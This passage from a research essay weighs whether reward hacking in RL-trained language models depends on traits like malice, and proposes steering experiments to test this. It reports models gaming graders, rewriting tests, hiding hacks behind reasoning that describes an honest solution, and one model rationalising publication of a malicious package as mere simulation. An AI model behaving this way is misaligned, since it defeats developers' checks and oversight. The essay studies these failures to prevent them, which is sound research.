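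*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tested this on a model that was learning new facts. Training a model on facts it can't already know may teach it to state things it is unsure of, and so to hallucinate. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 recent facts, each in 20 conversations. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it hallucinated more. Steering the finished model away from hallucination returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering also kept hallucination at the original level, and accuracy was 79%.

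These experiments all used supervised training on fixed answers. The follow-up contains no reinforcement learning, and it describes the original tests as training on datasets. Steering doesn't change those fixed answers, but in reinforcement learning the model is trained on its own outputs. Adding a malice direction while the model produces them could make it attempt more hacks, which would then earn reward and become habits sooner. Jose and Stastny raise the same worry about both prompts and steering.

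Even if preventative steering worked in reinforcement learning, it would probably produce a model like the one in the inoculation result, which hacks but isn't malicious. A test of substitution would suppress the trait instead.

### Two personas in one model

A null result from steering might also mean that the team measured the wrong persona. *RL creates split personas* predicts a pleasant chat persona and an unscrupulous coding one, and proposes how training could produce the split.

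A rewarded hack teaches the model a general lesson, that hacking is fine, and a specific one, that hacking is fine in situations like this one. Other training contradicts the general lesson but leaves much of the specific one intact. Suppose a model's log-odds of hacking are b + g in conversation and b + g + c in a graded coding task, where b is the starting value, g is the effect of the general lesson, and c is the effect of the specific one. Both g and c start at 0. Each rewarded hack adds 0.01 to both, and each clean conversation subtracts 0.01 from g. After 300 of each, g is back at 0 and c is 3. If the model started with a 5% chance of hacking, its chance is still 5% in conversation but is now 51% in graded coding tasks.

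Under this hypothesis, a persona includes beliefs as well as values. The essay cites a case in which Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a malicious software package during an evaluation. The model noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its connections. Believing that everything is a simulation carries no penalty if training never penalises a model for attacking something real.

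A trait direction taken from ordinary chat could then produce a null even though character matters. In the invented malice experiment, the direction had a 0.7 chance of being right. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model has split personas, in which case a chat direction has only a 0.2 chance of being right. The overall chance falls to 0.5, and after a null, a person who started at even odds would be 54% confident in the independence claim instead of 57%.

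### Steering towards an automated grader

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* is a test of the hypothesis by the researchers who proposed it. They wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a person would evaluate it. The researchers took the difference in activations at the end of the prompt as a direction and added it at one layer while the model worked on unrelated tests.

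Steering towards the script made Qwen less agreeable and more Machiavellian, and in two scenarios it more often let someone die or leaked company secrets. In a text adventure, it sought power and killed more often, but deceived and manipulated less. On a truthfulness test, it more often gave answers that it had identified as false, sometimes reasoning that trivia tests reward common misconceptions. Steering towards the human evaluator mostly had the opposite effects. For example, Qwen cheated less at chess against a much stronger program.

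On ImpossibleBench, steering towards the human evaluator had the opposite effect and increased hacking, which the researchers hadn't expected. The hacks came with long explanations of why the impossible tests left no other option, and the researchers suspect that Qwen expected someone to read these and considered the hack harmless. The steered model also flattered users more. Their explanation may be correct, but ImpossibleBench is the test most like the training that supposedly produces the hacking persona, so under the hypothesis its result should have been the easiest to predict.

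The prompts also vary two things at once, whether a script or a person grades the answer and whether the answer is graded on correctness or quality. One commenter separated the two and steered along each alone, and along a random direction. The table shows the results on School of Reward Hacks, a set of tasks with gameable grading instructions. A larger gap means more hacking, and positive doses steer towards the automated or correctness side.

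| Direction | Gap at −0.1 and +0.1 | Gap at −0.3 and +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 and 23 | 5 and 32 |
| Script or person only | 12 and 23 | 8 and 30 |
| Correctness or quality only | 18 and 15 | 11 and 16 |
| Random | 18 and 17 | 17 and 14 |

Hacking on these tasks depends almost entirely on whether a script or a person does the grading. The violent and disloyal choices mostly followed the other part, correctness or quality. Those results are unreliable at the higher dose, though, because the random direction also moved them by more than 40 percentage points.

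The original direction had a cosine of 0.02 with the direction for being ruthless rather than ethical, and 0.005 with the one for exploiting loopholes. Yet steering towards the script alone raised Qwen's score for seeking power from 19 to 42 and its score for Machiavellianism from 34 to 44. A direction can apparently be nearly orthogonal to a trait's direction and still bring out the trait, perhaps because later layers respond to the situation it represents. In such a case, a team might subtract ruthlessness at the same layer, find no effect, and miss the signal that was controlling both the personality and the hacking.

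These are early results from one model, and the researchers say they are unsure how to interpret them. A fairly easy next step would be to build the same trait direction twice, once from chat and once from graded coding tasks. If the two directions were nearly parallel and neither affected hacking, split personas would be a poor explanation for the null result.

### Is the model just pleasing the grader?

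Several commenters on the two posts doubt that a second persona is needed. The model may have one persona that works out what the grader rewards and produces it. Steering towards a script would then change only that persona's beliefs about what will earn reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides the main evidence for this view. The researchers train two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then measure how far the copies' behaviour diverges. They applied this method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The snapshots often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, and on some coding and alignment tasks they did so more as training went on.

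In reply, *RL creates split personas* points to behaviour that no sensible grader would want. A developer can train a model to answer with a single token whenever a prompt contains the word "banana", and the model presumably doesn't picture a grader who likes that. It is also unclear why an automated grader would approve of letting someone die. But the essay admits that split personas don't explain why models talk about graders more as training continues. It tentatively suggests that "the grader would want this" is a convenient justification for whatever earns reward. One commenter answers that thinking about graders seems to raise reward even when there is no misbehaviour to justify.

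Anthropic has since trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of real reward hacks. The resulting model did what it believed would score well, even when that was harmful or deceptive, and thought about graders far more than usual. It seemed aligned when nothing suggested grading. Supporters of both views can cite this result, because the split-persona view predicts the dependence on context and the other view predicts the preoccupation with graders.

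Another commenter asks what could count against the persona view if every inconsistency can be explained as a new split. The objection is fair, but the persona and grader-pleasing views make different predictions in at least one case. Suppose a coding task looks exactly like training, but the model has good reason to believe that this grader detects hacks and gives them zero. A grader-pleasing model should stop hacking, while a persona tied to the look of the task should keep hacking, at least until further training changes it. If the grader-pleasing view is right, steering on malice would give a null in either setting, and the direction worth steering is the one that represents the model's belief about what the grader rewards.

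## Which positive result would count against the selection argument

In the invented malice experiment, a person who starts at even odds should be only 57% confident in the independence claim after a null result. After a clear fall in hacking, the same person should be 84% confident that the hacking depends on malice. With the original guesses, a detected fall has a probability of 0.27 under the character account and at most 0.05 under the independence claim if flukes are the only other cause, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.4. But if there is a 20% chance that steering lowers hacking for some unrelated reason, the ratio drops to about 1.3 and the confidence to 57%. A positive result is therefore strong evidence only if the experimenter has ruled out false successes.

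### The claim that each success would damage

Suppose a team suppresses a trait in a finished coding model, hacking falls from 40% to 10%, and the steering passes every check. The independence claim is then false of that model, because most of its hacking depends on the trait. The result does not affect the substitution claim. Evidence against it would require hacking to stay low while the team keeps suppressing the trait during further reinforcement learning, on tasks where hacks remain available and earn full reward.

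No steering result can refute the reinforcement claim, which is about how an update affects an attempt that earned reward. If hacking stays low under steering, either the model produced no hacks or the updates strengthened them too little to matter, and both are consistent with the claim. A better test would be to measure the probability of a rewarded attempt just before and just after an update.

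### The decisive experiment

The team starts with a model that rarely hacks but reliably learns to under ordinary reinforcement learning. It trains some copies normally, some with the trait suppressed throughout, and some with an irrelevant direction suppressed. All copies get the same tasks and the same reward for hacking.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of attempts, because each run is only one observation of whether training produces a hacker. With three runs per group, if three of the six were going to become hackers regardless of steering, all three would fall in the unsteered group by chance 1 time in 20. With five runs per group and five hackers, the chance is 1 in 252. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) ran each of its eight main test set-ups ten times, which seems a reasonable standard.

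The trait direction has to come from examples that contain no hacking. Otherwise the team may just be removing the tactic, as with the direction that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* optimised on labelled hacks.

The model also has to know the exploit, or it may be behaving well only out of ignorance. The team can check this by asking the steered model to carry out the hack and confirming that it succeeds. Models can understand an exploit before they use it much. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed models directly for their understanding of an exploit during training, and the score rose about 40 steps before the hack rate did. The score predicted later hacking even in models that still hacked rarely, so the steered and unsteered copies should start with similar scores.

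For a result to count against the selection argument, the steered model must keep its skill and still recognize failure. A model that can no longer write working code may be unable to hack, and over-steering in *Breaking Bad* stopped Qwen from noticing that its tests had failed.

A fall should also be larger than the falls from steering with random directions and with meaningful but irrelevant ones, to rule out general disruption. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) provides a good example of such controls. Steering one layer of a Gemma model largely restored its behaviour under prompts that gave it a bad persona. The same dose at four other layers had no effect, and neither did steering with a direction for detecting those prompts. The researchers also say that the finding was data-driven and not preregistered.

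Steering must reduce hacking on exploits that the team did not use to choose the layer and dose. Otherwise, it may only disrupt one technique. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of exploit in text games and had a program record each use. GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing the hidden solution, but it exploited planted bugs in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and edited them in 5.7%. Some of these rates come from small samples (the 28% is probably 7 runs out of 25), but they differ too much between exploits to assume that a reduction in one carries over to others.

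Finally, the team has to check that the model hasn't moved to subtler hacks, which would lower the count without reducing the hacking. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough, because in some runs by Golechha and colleagues the model hacked while its reasoning described an honest solution. A better measure counts every attempt that earns the reward but fails a hidden check of the real task, whatever trick it used. This still misses correct solutions that come with a sabotaged test, which Deng and colleagues catch by checking whether the model's test function would accept a trivial placeholder.

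All of this needs a stopping rule fixed in advance, because a team that chooses when to stop can do so when hacking is low. Wu and Tang's models largely stopped hacking for a while and then resumed, so a run that ended during the lull would have looked like a success.

### When the model never tries the hack

Even this experiment can produce a false success. Suppose the model hacks in 1 of every 1,000 attempts before training, and suppressing the trait lowers this to 1 in 1,000,000. If the rates stayed there, 100,000 attempts would yield

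100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 hacks without steering

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 hacks with steering

A run of this length is realistic, since the 325 runs Deng and colleagues recorded average about 59,000 attempts each. Without steering, training reinforces the early hacks and the hacking rate rises. With steering, the chance of even one hack in the whole run is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, so the model may never learn to hack.

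The selection argument stands, because there was no hacking to reinforce. If the substitution claim is true, the probability of seeing no hacking in such a run is still at least 0.905, and if it is false, the probability is about 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1.1, which moves a person from even odds to about 52% against the claim. Ten such runs would contain one hack in total on average, and a single update is unlikely to make hacking habitual.

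EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes the same argument about exploration. If a hack is so rare that a run will almost certainly never sample it, the run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. But that rate is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000,000, a team needs about three million attempts without a hack. EleutherAI tried a method that needs fewer attempts on GPT-OSS-20B. It started the model's reasoning with text that suggested exploits, then corrected for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were too low by factors of about 600 to 100,000.

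The method failed because most early exploits looked accidental. At one early stage, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model was learning from example answers, so results may differ under reinforcement learning. But if half of a model's initial hacks are accidents, suppressing malice would at best lower the hack rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The run would still contain about 50 hacks to reinforce, so neither side could easily attribute an unfavorable result to too little exploration.

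Some researchers doubt that a hack's rarity protects a model from learning it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports on small Llama models that wrote stories about an ancient forest and were secretly rewarded for using a particular word. "Midnight" went from 1.56% of stories to half of them within 18 steps, and "Tuesday" went from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100. The company concludes that rare hacks only take longer to learn, and that no level of rarity is safe.

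The experiment doesn't support that conclusion for very rare hacks. At 128 attempts per step, the model wrote 12,800 stories in 100 steps. At the starting rate, about 20 of those would mention "Tuesday". At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the expected number would be 0.013. The starting rate for "Tuesday" is also uncertain because it probably comes from a single story, since all the published baselines are multiples of 1 in 640.

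### Seeding the hacks

To rule out exploration as the explanation, the team can seed the model with hacks before the main training begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small number of hacks can be enough. The models had to reach a target number with arithmetic, but could also rewrite the test or the problem. When hacking was possible and rewarded, only two of eight models learned it. The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, including around 190 hacks. Most of these models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to hack, although nobody was steering it. The decisive experiment therefore needs unsteered copies seeded with the same hacks.

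In the seeded variant, the team would adjust the number of examples until every group hacked in about 1 of 1,000 attempts with its steering on. It would then remove the examples and begin reinforcement learning. The steered copies would produce enough hacks to learn from. If the unsteered copies became hackers and the steered ones didn't, a lack of exploration could not explain the difference.

A drawback of seeds is that they can determine which hack the model learns. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test function, one of the tricks o4-mini had used, while a smaller Qwen model that learned without seeds changed the target number. So the seeded variant tests whether training strengthens a replacement route the team supplied, but not whether the model would have found one by itself. Using documents that describe hacking instead, as Golechha and colleagues did in some runs,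 would leave more for the model to discover.

A seeded hack can fail even though every rewarded hack becomes more likely, because a hack on one task also has to make hacking more likely on others. If a hundred hacks were spread over a thousand tasks and the model had to learn each task separately, most tasks would have no hack to learn from. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks, and suggests that their hacking did not generalise well from one coding problem to another.

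A trait might allow a hack learned on one task to spread to others. A model that learns "I cut corners" from one rewarded hack, rather than just a trick for a particular test, can apply that lesson everywhere. Suppressing the trait would then keep each hack confined to the task where the model learned it. This is the most plausible way the decisive experiment could support the character account, and the reinforcement claim could still be true.

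### Would more training have brought the hacking back?

Defenders of the selection argument can reply that the steered model would have learned to hack with more training. This is a fair prediction if they say how much more, preferably before the experiment. It is especially reasonable if the hack rate is still rising when the run ends.

Deng and colleagues show that such forecasts are possible. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. A higher starting rate did not always bring an earlier onset, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed. Task order, learning rate and the number of attempts per task all mattered. Their simulator, SimHack, learns from a few runs how outcomes on each task change behaviour on that task and the others. After learning from ten runs of a small model, it predicted the median onset in a larger one with an average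 error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five real runs of the larger model.

A team could fit this simulator to unsteered runs, give it the steered model's starting hack rates, and forecast when hacking should take over. If hacking takes over when predicted, steering changed only the starting point. If the forecast is step 300 and the steered runs still have no hacks at step 1,500, suppressing the trait probably changed how hacks spread, and the reply fails. The forecast needs measurable starting rates, though. The simulator replaces a rate of zero with a small positive number, so for a hack nobody has observed, the predicted onset depends partly on the number chosen.

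The stopping rule should count rewarded hacks as well as steps. For example, the team could train until each steered run has produced five times as many rewarded hacks as the slowest unsteered run needed to reach onset. If a run reaches a maximum length before that, the team should call it uninformative. The rule also has to allow for slow exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models learned to exploit a grader's preferences about tone and word choice early, but learned to praise themselves later. The researchers dated each onset using 12 pairs of thresholds fixed in advance, and five of the researchers checked the results blind.

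The reply becomes untestable if its defenders ask for more training after every run without a hack. Any hack with a probability above zero will turn up eventually. If the probability is 1 in 1,000,000 per attempt, three million attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the hack at least once, and if it is 1 in 1,000,000,000, the same chance takes three billion attempts. The substitution claim is then about unlimited training. That claim is probably true, but it doesn't help a developer decide when to stop.

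A delay in hacking may be useful to developers, but it doesn't refute the substitution claim, which predicts that hacking will eventually arrive. Deng and colleagues postponed onset by an average of 96.6% without any steering, by using the simulator to choose better task orders. A steered run that takes twice as long to start hacking therefore shows little about character. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a delay, from restricting updates to directions taken from clean training.

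### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

The closest existing experiment changed character through reward instead of steering. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The comparison model had the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

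In the most relevant version, all the new conversations were about health. On impossible coding tasks, the model's score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where a higher score means less reward hacking. It also improved on 16 of 18 other evaluations outside health. Training a model to be honest about a doubtful medical study apparently made it less likely to fake a test result, which is hard to explain if its hacking has nothing to do with character.

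Neither a loss of skill nor more frequent refusals seems likely to explain the better alignment scores. A version trained on many subjects solved 30.5% of a set of realistic software tasks, compared with 23.4% for the comparison model, so its skill was intact. It refused more often on alignment evaluations (23.9% against 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions both models answered.

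The control for the reward is less complete. The researchers trained another model on the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement on ten evaluations. None of the ten measured reward hacking in code, so this control doesn't establish why hacking fell. The evidence for one underlying good character is also modest. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between alignment evaluations was 0.107, which is more than chance but not much.

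This is good evidence against the independence claim, but little evidence about substitution. The team added a reward for good behaviour and blocked no route to hacking, so a defender of the selection argument can say that the model again learned what was rewarded. The other 95% of the data was a standard mix. If that mix included rewarded hacks, the good traits persisted despite some pressure to hack; otherwise, nothing in training rewarded a return to hacking.

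Jagadeesh and colleagues did test whether the traits would last, by training the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had this reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that any long reinforcement learning might protect the model in the same way. A test of substitution would instead put the model into coding tasks where hacks earn full reward. In its work on automated alignment researchers, Anthropic similarly did not check whether improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

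### Choosing the motive and leaving the reward

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes what a model tries during training from why it tries it. A model that edits a test because the task seems broken earns the same reward as one that edits it because it believes it has found an exploit. The essay proposes steering or capping persona directions so that the model explores benign motives. High rewards remain within reach, so training creates less pressure to work around the intervention.

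The proposal is almost the opposite of the decisive experiment, which creates as much pressure as possible by cutting the model off from a rewarded behaviour. If the proposal worked in a hackable environment, the model might hack as often as before but have a better character. That would fit the substitution claim well, because training would have reached the same hack through a different motive. The essay also warns that the model might learn only to describe its motives kindly.

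One of its notes predicts that capping should work when it steers training between roughly equal paths, but that if reward strongly favours the blocked region, training will eventually get around the cap in a way that the direction doesn't register. The decisive experiment could test this by recording how often and how strongly the cap acts, as the note recommends. If the cap acts more and more while hacking stays low, training is pushing the model towards the blocked region. If it acts less while hacking rises, the model has probably learned to get around it.

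### Outcomes and what they support

The table assumes that the steered model passed the checks on skill, knowledge and control directions. The reinforcement claim survives every row.

| Result | Independence claim | Substitution claim |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model: hacking falls on known and unseen exploits | False of this model, at least in part | Untested |
| Finished model: hacking falls only on known exploits | Doubtful for those exploits only | Untested |
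| Finished model: no change, with a tight interval | Supported for the traits steered | Untested |
| Training with the trait suppressed: almost no hacks occur and the model learns none | Doubtful for the starting model, if steering caused the low rate | Untested, because there was nothing to reinforce |
| Seeded training with the trait suppressed: rewarded hacks occur but never spread, while unsteered copies become hackers | Probably false of the unsteered copies | Strong evidence against it, for this trait and length of training |
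| Training with the trait suppressed: hacking spreads and the trait stays low | Supported for the trained model | Supported, even if the hacking arrives late |
| Training with the trait suppressed: hacking spreads and the trait returns in another form | Undecided | Weakly supported, because training restored the trait instead of replacing it |
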